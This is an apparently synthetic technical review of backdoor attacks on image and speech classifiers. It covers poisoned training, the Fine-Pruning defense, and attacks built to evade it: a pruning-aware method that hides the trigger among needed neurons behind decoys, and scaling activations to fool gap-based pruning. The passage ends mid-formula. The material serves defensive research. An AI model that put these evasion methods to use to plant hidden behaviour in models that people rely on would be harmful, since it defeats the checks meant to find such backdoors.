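# Backdoor attacks on neural networks that survive neuron pruning

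## Backdoors and the neurons that defenses look for

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behavior that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or change that the attacker chose beforehand. On other inputs, the network performs about as well as one trained without a backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually picks one target class and makes the network assign any picture with the trigger to it.

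In *BadNets*, an early example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of U.S. traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a small sticker. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoored network behaves normally on ordinary pictures, so many defenses search inside it for the neurons that respond to the trigger and prune them, usually by setting their output to zero. Pruning works if those neurons exist and can be distinguished from the rest.

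### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A network is a stack of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The usual function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the convolutional layers of image networks, one filter slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers who study pruning count each channel as one neuron. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the correct labels.

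To plant a backdoor, an attacker copies some of the training pictures, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label of the target class and mixes them back in. Training then runs as usual. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the result as

$$\theta_{bd} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big) + \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,e_p\big)\Big]$$

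where $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for picture $x$ with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, $y_i$ the correct label, $\delta$ the trigger and $e_p$ the label of the target class $p$. The left-hand term is ordinary training. The right-hand term is small only when the network puts pictures with the trigger into class $p$. The formula adds the trigger to every picture, but in practice a fraction is enough; Iwahana and colleagues poison 10% in their own experiments.

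A network learns the trigger easily because the training data contains the same picture twice under different labels, and only the trigger distinguishes the two copies. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *ABS* that a uniform trigger becomes a strong feature of the target class, much as wings are a feature of airplanes. The trigger can be as small as one pixel. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in a corner that was always dark in the original images. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network.

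### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs classified as the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

An attacker who wants any wrong answer has no target class, so attack success has to be defined differently. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines it as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

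An attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) to be high. The recipient of a model tests it on held-out data and rejects it if the accuracy is too low, but the held-out data contain no triggers, so the test does not reveal the backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment, the detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% on clean images. The one with a yellow-square trigger averaged 89.3%, and it misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. A defender wants to lower ASR without losing clean accuracy, and ASR alone can mislead. Iwahana and colleagues report that a pruning defense left a ten-class network with 10.23% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%. That accuracy is about chance level, so the network most likely put nearly every image into the target class, with or without a trigger.

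### Who plants the backdoor

Some attackers can only add poisoned images to a dataset that someone else trains on. A training-control attacker, also called a supply-chain attacker, trains the model and gives it to the victim, who may have outsourced the training to a cloud service or downloaded a pre-trained model from a public repository to adapt it to a new task. Gu and colleagues let this attacker change anything in the training procedure, and even set the weights by hand, as long as the model keeps the architecture the user specified and reaches the accuracy the user expects. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that changing the weights directly gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning does, and that this freedom helps the attacker evade defenses.

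Most attacks that hide from neuron-level defenses need control of training. A poisoned dataset determines what the network learns to output, but not which neurons produce that output. To control which neurons are used, the attacker has to add a term to the loss, alter the weights between rounds of training, or edit the finished model. Someone who trains their own model on pictures from the internet is therefore exposed to poisoned data but not to these methods, while someone who downloads trained weights is exposed to both.

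The defender in this setting has the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures, but no example of the trigger. In the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, the clean pictures are 5% of the training set. Besides pruning, the defender can fine-tune the received model, which means training it briefly on the clean pictures.

### Why a few neurons might carry the backdoor

The simplest backdoor would be a separate trigger detector that runs beside the normal network and overrides its output. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker cannot add one, because the user has fixed the architecture, so training has to fit the detector into the existing layers. Something like a separate detector still formed in their networks. In the digit network, some first-layer filters served only to recognize the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, perhaps because its signs appeared at many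 sizes and angles, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the image. The trigger did not change the activity of the other neurons in that layer.

They also intervened on these groups, which is better evidence than a plot of activations. They multiplied the weights leading into the three groups by a factor $k$, then retrained the final layers to classify Swedish traffic signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. Without amplification, the adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. These fell to 68.3% and 45.1% at $k = 20$, and to 59.4% and 30.8% at $k = 100$. Amplifying the groups reduced accuracy much more on triggered signs than on clean ones, so the backdoor worked through these groups.

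Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found neurons that fire only for triggered inputs in both a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network. They argued that a network that learns an extra rule without doing worse on its original task must have had spare capacity, and that the rule can be stored in neurons the task leaves idle. Their defense, Fine-Pruning, removes those neurons and then fine-tunes the network. Their argument doesn't show that a backdoor must use idle neurons, and they also built an attack that keeps it out of them.

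### What a defender can measure in a neuron

An inactive neuron can be a sign of a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg call a neuron dormant when its output is zero, but in practice defenders look for neurons whose average activation on clean inputs is at or near zero. This is the easiest signal to collect, since it takes a few clean images and one pass of each through the network. It is also ambiguous, because many neurons in a large network are inactive for reasons unrelated to any attack.

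A neuron can also betray a backdoor by changing when the trigger appears. The usual measure is the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined for channel $k$ of layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \big\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \big\|_2$$

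Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test pictures, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's grid of activations for picture $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger added. The double bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each grid position. The score is the average of this length over the pictures in $\mathcal{D}$. A channel that does not respond to the trigger scores zero.

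Papers differ in what they compute under this name. Iwahana and colleagues average the signed difference, triggered minus clean, which keeps the direction of the change but lets increases and decreases cancel. If a neuron rises by 2 on half the pictures and falls by 2 on the other half, its signed average is 0, while Zheng and colleagues' formula gives 2.

A defender cannot compute TAC because its formula includes the trigger $\delta$, but the attacker can, and so can a researcher who planted the backdoor to study it. Zheng and colleagues propose TAC for analysis, not as a defense. Defenders therefore use substitutes. Zheng and colleagues use the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), an upper limit on how strongly a channel can react to any change in the input, which they compute from the weights alone. In a backdoored network they examined, most channels with outlying TAC also had an abnormally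 high bound. Iwahana and colleagues use clean images to compute the smallest single shift in the last hidden layer that would push all of them into a given class. They suspect the class for which this shift is unusually small, and they use the shift as an estimate of TAC. Other defenses reconstruct a trigger by optimization, called trigger inversion, and measure how each neuron responds to the reconstruction.

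The remaining signal is how much a single neuron can raise the score of the target class. A defender can test for this without the trigger by running a clean picture through the network, holding the other neurons of a layer fixed, and varying one neuron's activation while watching the output. ABS, the method of Liu, Lee and colleagues, does this systematically. In their worked example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture of an airplane, and forcing it to 70 raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's answer. They call such a neuron compromised. A benign neuron that represents a distinctive feature of a class can have a similar effect, so ABS then tries to construct an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron into the critical range and makes the network classify pictures of all classes as the target. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge a weak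 point, which is that the method assumes one neuron is enough and the backdoor does not depend on a group acting together.

### Overlap, shrinking and spreading

An attacker who knows what the defender measures can design a backdoor to evade it. One way is overlap, in which the backdoor uses the same neurons as the normal task. The backdoor neurons are then no longer silent on clean inputs, and pruning them lowers clean accuracy. ReLU makes overlap possible because its output has no upper limit, so a network can encode the trigger in how strongly a neuron fires instead of in which neuron fires. Overlap alone does not reduce TAC, because the activation of a neuron that is active on clean inputs can still rise sharply when the trigger appears.

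Shrinking goes after that jump. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered a defense that ranks neurons by the gap between the mean activation on clean inputs, $\bar z_c$, and the mean on triggered inputs, $\bar z_b$. Scaling a neuron's activations by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1 scales the gap as well:

$$|k\bar z_c - k\bar z_b| = k\,|\bar z_c - \bar z_b|$$

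Scaling the neuron by $k = 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$, the values they used, moves it to the bottom of the ranking. The neuron can keep its function, because the next layer can multiply its output by $1/k$ to recover the original signal. The backdoor stays in the same place, and only the defender's measurement changes. But a neuron scaled down this far is also nearly inactive on clean inputs, so a defender who looks for inactive neurons should reach it early.

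Spreading the trigger response across many neurons keeps any one of them from standing out. Suppose the trigger must add 10 points to the target class's score for that class to win. One neuron can supply all 10, or a hundred neurons can supply 0.1 each. With a hundred, turning up one neuron by a normal amount has little effect, and pruning any ten still leaves 9 points. The number of tests grows quickly when a defense checks groups instead of single neurons, since a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples.

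The three methods can occur together, but they are distinct, and overlap can even concentrate a backdoor instead of spreading it. In the overlap attack of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, clean and triggered inputs activated about 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network. That backdoor survived pruning although it was more concentrated than an ordinary one.

Survival after pruning is therefore weak evidence of spreading, and some backdoors survive with no attempt to hide. Iwahana and colleagues, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, both tested two plain data-poisoning attacks, BadNets and Blend, on ResNet-18 networks using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the picture, while Blend mixes in a faint second image. Neither attack includes any step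 to overlap, shrink or spread. The table gives the ASR before and after two defenses, Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which adds adversarial noise to the weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to it.

| Attack | Measured by | ASR with no defense | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Iwahana and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 2.67% |
| BadNets | Xu and colleagues | 100% | 71.71% | 1.06% |
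| Blend | Iwahana and colleagues | 99.91% | 13.96% | 91.12% |
| Blend | Xu and colleagues | 100% | 99.99% | 0.33% |

In the BadNets rows, the backdoor mostly or entirely survives a defense that looks for dormant neurons but fails against one that looks for sensitive neurons. A defender could still single out the neurons that held the backdoor, but Fine-Pruning ranked neurons by the wrong property. The Blend rows contradict each other. The two teams poisoned different shares of the data (10% and 5%) and gave ANP different amounts of clean data (5% and 1% of the training set). Either difference, or the tuning of the defenses, might explain the reversal. To show that a backdoor is spread across many neurons, one has to measure how evenly the trigger response is divided among them and how many must be removed before the ASR falls.

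## Fine-Pruning and the attack that hides among needed neurons

Liu and colleagues tested their spare-capacity argument in 2018. They built a defense that removes idle neurons, then an attack that keeps the backdoor out of those neurons, and then Fine-Pruning, a second defense that counters the attack. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that Fine-Pruning was the third most common baseline.

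### Pruning from the most dormant neuron upward

The defender runs clean validation inputs through the received network and records each neuron's mean activation. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, lowest mean first, and measures accuracy after each removal. Pruning stops when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments). None of this requires training, so it takes little more computation than running the network.

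Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. Later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there changes the network's behavior more than removing one near the input.

They tried the defense on three backdoored networks:

- A face recognizer for 1,283 people names one chosen person whenever the face in the picture wears a particular pair of sunglasses. To plant this, the attacker pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 people and relabelled the pictures.
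- A recognizer of spoken digits answers with the next digit up when it hears a certain noise pattern. The attacker added 300 noisy samples to 3,000 clean ones.
- A detector of stop, speed-limit and warning signs gives either of the two wrong answers when a sign carries a Post-it note. The attacker copied all 6,889 training images, added the note and gave each copy a random wrong label. This attack is untargeted, so its ASR compares accuracy on triggered signs with accuracy on clean ones.

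Pruning has roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The defender then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons that the normal task needs, and stops pruning when accuracy drops.

The table illustrates this with invented mean activations for a layer with ten channels. Its two right-hand columns are for the pruning-aware attack described below.

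| Channel | Ordinary backdoor, clean inputs | Ordinary backdoor, triggered inputs | Pruning-aware backdoor, clean inputs | Pruning-aware backdoor, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
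| 8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.90 |
| 9 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 |

Suppose the network with the ordinary backdoor starts at 95% clean accuracy and 100% ASR. The defender sees only the clean accuracy column and removes channels from the top down. Removing channels 1 to 4 changes neither number. Removing 5 and 6 brings ASR close to zero and leaves accuracy at 95%. Removing channel 7 lowers accuracy to 93%, which is within the limit, but removing channel 8 lowers it to 88%, which is too low. The defender restores channel 8 and keeps the network with channels 8, 9 and 10. Removing channel 6 had already disabled the backdoor, but the defender could not see that, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

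All six channels are nearly inactive on clean inputs, so the ranking does not separate channels 1 to 4 from channels 5 and 6. In a real network, idle neurons and backdoor neurons could appear in any order in the ranking. The defense only requires that both kinds come before the neurons that do useful work, and that the defender keeps pruning until accuracy drops.

In the three real networks, ASR fell sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, and at that point clean accuracy was still close to its original value. Pruning until the 4% limit took ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The paper's figures for the undefended networks differ by about a point from one passage to another.)

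### The pruning-aware attack

The defense works only if the backdoor has its own neurons. Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls the training could produce a network whose backdoor has no neurons of its own. Their attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains the network on clean data, as an honest supplier would.
2. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons from the last convolutional layer. How many to prune is the attacker's choice.
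3. The attacker trains the smaller network again, this time on poisoned data. The idle neurons are gone, so training has to fit the trigger response into the neurons that already serve the normal task. If clean accuracy or ASR comes out too low, the attacker puts one neuron back and trains again, until both are satisfactory.
4. The attacker restores the missing neurons, because the user specified the architecture and would notice a smaller layer. The restored neurons get back their earlier weights, but the attacker lowers their biases, the constants added before ReLU. A low enough bias keeps the sum negative on clean inputs, so ReLU outputs zero.

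The restored neurons are decoys. They have the layer's lowest activations on clean inputs, so the defender prunes them first, which leaves the backdoor intact. They also don't look suspicious, because their weights are the ones they would have in an honestly trained network, where they would be dormant too.

The right-hand columns of the ten-channel table show the finished layer. Channels 1 to 6 are decoys. The trigger now acts on channels 7, 8 and 10, which the normal task also uses. It pushes channel 8 far above its usual level and reduces the other two almost to zero. Liu and colleagues mention both mechanisms. When a defender prunes this layer, removing channel 7 lowers accuracy by more than the defender's limit before the backdoor is gone.

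This attack concentrates the backdoor in neurons that the normal task also needs. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant for both clean and triggered inputs, a larger share than in the ordinary backdoored network. Both kinds of input activated the same remaining 16%. The shared neurons made up about 15% of the layer in the speech network, or some 38 of its 256 channels, and about 3% in the traffic-sign network. The backdoor may depend heavily on these neurons, but they survive pruning because the normal task cannot do without them, whereas a backdoor spread across many neurons would survive because it depends little on any one of them.

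### What the attack gains and what it costs

The attack worked against pruning alone on all three networks, though in different ways. In the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before ASR dropped. In the speech network, the two fell together, and pruning until ASR reached 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, pruning lowered clean accuracy and left ASR high.

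Without any defense, the pruning-aware attack performed almost as well as the ordinary backdoor on faces and speech. Clean accuracy was 0.4 and 0.2 points lower, and ASR differed by a point or less. The difference was larger on the traffic-sign network, where ASR fell from 99% to 90% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.0%, although Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as the same for both attacks on all three networks. By their definition of untargeted success, these figures mean that the detector still read about 8% of the signs with a Post-it note correctly, compared with less than 1% under the ordinary backdoor. The traffic-sign network also had the smallest set of shared neurons, 3% of a layer. That may be too few for both tasks, but one network isn't enough evidence to tell.

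A buyer who compares the detector's accuracy with the figure promised in a contract might notice the missing 2.9 points. In step 3, the attacker can put neurons back until accuracy recovers, but the retrained network may then use some neurons only for the backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning might reach a shared neuron

Fine-tuning usually uses a smaller learning rate than the original training. It takes more computation than pruning but far less than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, their speech network, in under an hour, while full training can take more than six days.

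They argue that fine-tuning on its own leaves an ordinary backdoor in place, because gradient descent does not update a dormant neuron. Take a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and output $a = \max(0, s)$, where $s = w\cdot a_{\text{prev}} + b$ and $a_{\text{prev}}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer. Let $v$ be the weight from this neuron to some neuron in the next layer, whose own sum is $s'$. For one clean input, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ has the gradients

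$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{1}[s>0]\,a_{\text{prev}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s'}\,a$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s>0]$ is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the neuron is dormant on this input, then $s$ is not positive and $a$ is zero, so both gradients vanish. If it is dormant on every clean input, the gradients vanish throughout fine-tuning, and the weights that detect the trigger and those that pass the signal on keep their values.

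A neuron that the backdoor shares with the normal task fires on clean inputs, so its gradients can be nonzero and fine-tuning can change its weights. The pruning-aware attacker escapes pruning by moving the backdoor into neurons that fine-tuning updates.

In Fine-Pruning, the defender prunes the network as before and then fine-tunes what is left. If the backdoor is an ordinary one, pruning removes its neurons and fine-tuning restores the lost accuracy. In the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoys, but fine-tuning then overwrites the neurons that the backdoor shares with the network's normal task.

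The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for all three networks.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
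| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and reduced the success rate of the two targeted backdoors to 2% or less. These results are clear, but the explanation given for them is less certain.

If fine-tuning misses dormant backdoor neurons but changes shared ones, it should do little against the ordinary attack and much more against the pruning-aware one. This held in the traffic-sign network, where fine-tuning removed 7% of the ordinary attack's success and 53% of the pruning-aware attack's. In the speech network, however, it removed 44% of the ordinary attack's success and only 33% of the pruning-aware attack's. In the face network, fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor, even though this was where Liu and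 colleagues had plotted the dormant backdoor neurons most clearly. Some of those neurons may have received gradients, since a neuron with low mean activation can still fire on a few inputs. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which alters the signal reaching a dormant neuron.

The pruning-aware speech network raises another difficulty. If pruning removed only inert decoys there, Fine-Pruning should do about as well as fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues write that the two work equally well against this attacker, but their table lists an ASR of 52% after fine-tuning and 0% after Fine-Pruning.

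Later measurements suggest an explanation. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blend backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients of all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer were very small. When the neurons were ordered by trigger-activated change (TAC), those closely tied to the backdoor did not differ noticeably from the rest. Zhu and colleagues reason that a network which already fits the clean data has almost no loss left to reduce, so fine-tuning barely moves any weight, whether or not the backdoor shares it with the clean task.

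Pruning up to the accuracy limit damages the normal task, which raises the loss and gives fine-tuning something to correct in the surviving neurons, including those that carry the backdoor. That would account for the drop from 52% to 0%, though nobody has tested this explanation on the speech network.

Researchers have not settled why fine-tuning fails. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason as Liu and colleagues, that clean data do not activate the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that the network is stuck in a region of weights where the loss on triggered inputs stays low, and that ordinary fine-tuning has difficulty moving it out even with all the available clean data. Both explanations can be true, since the clean loss contains no term that rewards forgetting the trigger.

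### The utility matrix

Fine-tuning did so well against the pruning-aware attack that a defender might skip the pruning. Liu and colleagues address this with a zero-sum game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR and the attacker's is the negative of that. The speech rows below are theirs, and the others are calculated from the results table with the same formula.

| Network | Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
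|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Fine-Pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-Pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |
| Face | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Face | Fine-Pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |

For speech and traffic signs, Fine-Pruning works better than fine-tuning whichever attack the supplier used, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attack. For faces, the choice between the two defenses makes no practical difference.

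The speech results do not fit Liu and colleagues' claim that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wants the defender's utility to be as low as possible. With fine-tuning on the speech network, that utility is 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, so the pruning-aware attack is the better choice. The traffic-sign results do support the claim, with utilities of −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. The attacker's best choice therefore depends on the network, but the advice to the defender holds in both cases.

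The zero-sum assumption also describes the two parties poorly. It counts any fall in clean accuracy as a gain for the attacker, but the attacker needs clean accuracy to stay high, or the user will reject the model. It also weighs a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally, which a defender who uses the face recognizer to guard a door probably would not do. The defender would still choose Fine-Pruning under different weights. On the speech network, it remains ahead even if a point of ASR counts for only a hundredth as much as a point of accuracy, and on traffic signs it is better on both measures.

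A more serious gap is that the table has no column for an attack designed against Fine-Pruning. The pruning-aware attack was designed to survive pruning alone, and on the speech network it does slightly worse than the ordinary attack when the defender also fine-tunes. The rule that one should always prune first also does not hold for every backdoor. Zhu and colleagues compared Fine-Pruning with fine-tuning on ten attacks against CIFAR-10 networks. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 21.72% and fine-tuning 38.81%, but against a clean-label attack, which poisons pictures without changing their labels, Fine-Pruning left 78.72% and fine-tuning 10.76%.

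### Overlap without an attacker who plans it

A backdoor can also end up sharing neurons with the normal task without anyone arranging it. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020), the latter a co-proposer of Fine-Pruning, revisited the sunglasses backdoor. They varied ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimizer, and found a version whose backdoor neurons also fired on clean inputs. Fine-Pruning lowered its ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Across the nine backdoored networks they compared, Fine-Pruning brought the ASR below 20% on just one.

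All three inventors of Fine-Pruning also contributed to *NNoculation* (2020), by Veldanda, Liu and colleagues. The team found that in several backdoored networks, clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons, and pruning those neurons reduced accuracy, which retraining could not restore. Many of the networks have identical undefended figures in the two papers, so they are very likely the same networks, but the results after Fine-Pruning differ widely. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

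| Network and trigger | No defense | Fine-Pruning, Veldanda and Garg | Fine-Pruning, Veldanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.89 / 99.98 | 97.18 / 95.97 | 91.40 / 30.12 |
| Faces, lipstick | 97.19 / 91.51 | 97.86 / 90.53 | 91.58 / 1.67 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 95.46 / 99.82 | 94.58 / 99.69 | 92.25 / 24.12 |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 95.08 / 90.06 | 95.37 / 45.50 | 88.38 / 3.79 |
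| CIFAR-10, two shapes together | 87.71 / 99.90 | 88.26 / 99.62 | 78.77 / 42.28 |

The results most likely differ because the defender pruned by different amounts. When accuracy drops by less than a point, the backdoors mostly remain. When it drops by three to nine points, ASR falls a long way, though it stays above 20% for the sunglasses, the Post-it note and the two shapes. The sunglasses backdoor, for example, looks nearly untouched in one column and mostly gone in the other. A single ASR after Fine-Pruning therefore means little unless the accuracy loss is reported with it.

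An attacker who does not control training can also produce overlap between backdoor and clean neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange pulses instead of continuous values. Pruning the layer before the output, with up to four points of accuracy lost, left ASR unchanged in some cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to the trigger ending up in neurons that clean samples already use.

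### Limits of the 2018 results

Liu and colleagues experimented on three convolutional networks with ReLU, all small by present standards, and say they cannot be sure the defense carries over to other architectures, such as the recurrent networks then common for language. They pruned one layer in each network, and their attacker arranged the overlap in that same layer. They did not test whether pruning several layers would break the attack, or whether an attacker could arrange overlap throughout a network. The results table gives one figure per cell, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

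Fine-Pruning did worst against the traffic-sign backdoor, leaving an ASR of 29% after the ordinary attack and 37% after the pruning-aware one. Liu and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is easier, since any wrong answer counts as success. Still, the repaired detector correctly read only about 62% of the signs with a Post-it note after the ordinary attack and 55% after the pruning-aware one, against 87% of clean signs. Part of that gap may come from the note itself, which covers some of the sign and could also confuse a detector without a backdoor. Testing such a detector on the same signs would show how much.

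Fine-Pruning's effect on clean accuracy depends on how much clean data the defender has and how the network was trained. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured how much accuracy defenses lose when there is nothing to remove, using practically clean networks trained with at most ten poisoned images and showing no working backdoor. Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. When the training recipe lowered the learning rate toward the end, as is usual, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by about a point. When the recipe never lowered it, the network started out less accurate and gained between 1.7 and 2 points. The traffic-sign detector in the 2018 experiments gained 2.4 points from Fine-Pruning after the ordinary attack and 5.4 after the pruning-aware one. Such gains may reflect an undertrained starting network more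 than a removal method that preserves accuracy. In *TARE*, Fine-Pruning removed a BadNets backdoor in all eleven repeated runs, but against four other attacks, three defenses of this family together succeeded in 1 of 69 tries.

Liu and colleagues described fine-tuning as ordinary training that starts from weights the attacker chose. The backdoor can survive if those weights are near a minimum of the clean loss that still contains it, and they had no proof that an attacker cannot find such weights. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this amounts to training from scratch, which is certain to remove the backdoor but loses the savings that led the user to outsource the training. They left open how much noise would be enough.

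## Making triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network

Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by their activity on clean inputs, because the defender has no trigger to test them with. A defender who reconstructs the trigger can test neurons more directly, by measuring how much each one's activation changes when the trigger appears. In 2019 Tan and Shokri attacked defenses that compare activations in this way. Their attacker controls training and adds a loss term that trains the network to produce similar activations for triggered and clean inputs in one hidden layer. One version targets a single pruning rule, and the other is meant to work against any defense that compares the two kinds of input.

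### Pruning by the activation gap

The pruning rule comes from Neural Cleanse, a defense that begins with trigger inversion. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest input change that makes the network assign every clean picture to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, it is probably the target class, and the change approximates the trigger. The defender then runs pictures through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger and prunes neurons in order of the gap between their two mean activations, largest first. Pruning stops when the reconstructed trigger no longer works, a signal that Fine-Pruning lacks.

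Tan and Shokri gave the defender the real trigger, which is equivalent to assuming that inversion had worked perfectly. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of the picture, which they added to 5% of the training set. They tested two convolutional architectures, DenseNet and VGG, training each on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the DenseNet trained on GTSRB, pruning by the gap reduced ASR to 0% and lowered accuracy by about 8%.

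In two of the four networks, DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG on GTSRB, the rule failed against the ordinary backdoor. Accuracy on the normal task fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared, even though the attacker had done nothing to hide the backdoor and the defender had the exact trigger. Tan and Shokri left these two networks out of their pruning experiments, which is reasonable, since an attack cannot be shown to defeat a defense that already fails.

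### Scaling down the suspect neurons

To evade the gap rule, the attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored network with weights $\theta$ and runs the pruning defense on it until accuracy has fallen by 8%. The pruned neurons form a set $N_b$ of suspects. The attacker then trains a new set of weights $\theta'$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rep}\big(z_{\theta'}(x),\, t(x)\big), \qquad t_n(x) = s_n\, z_{\theta,n}(x)$$

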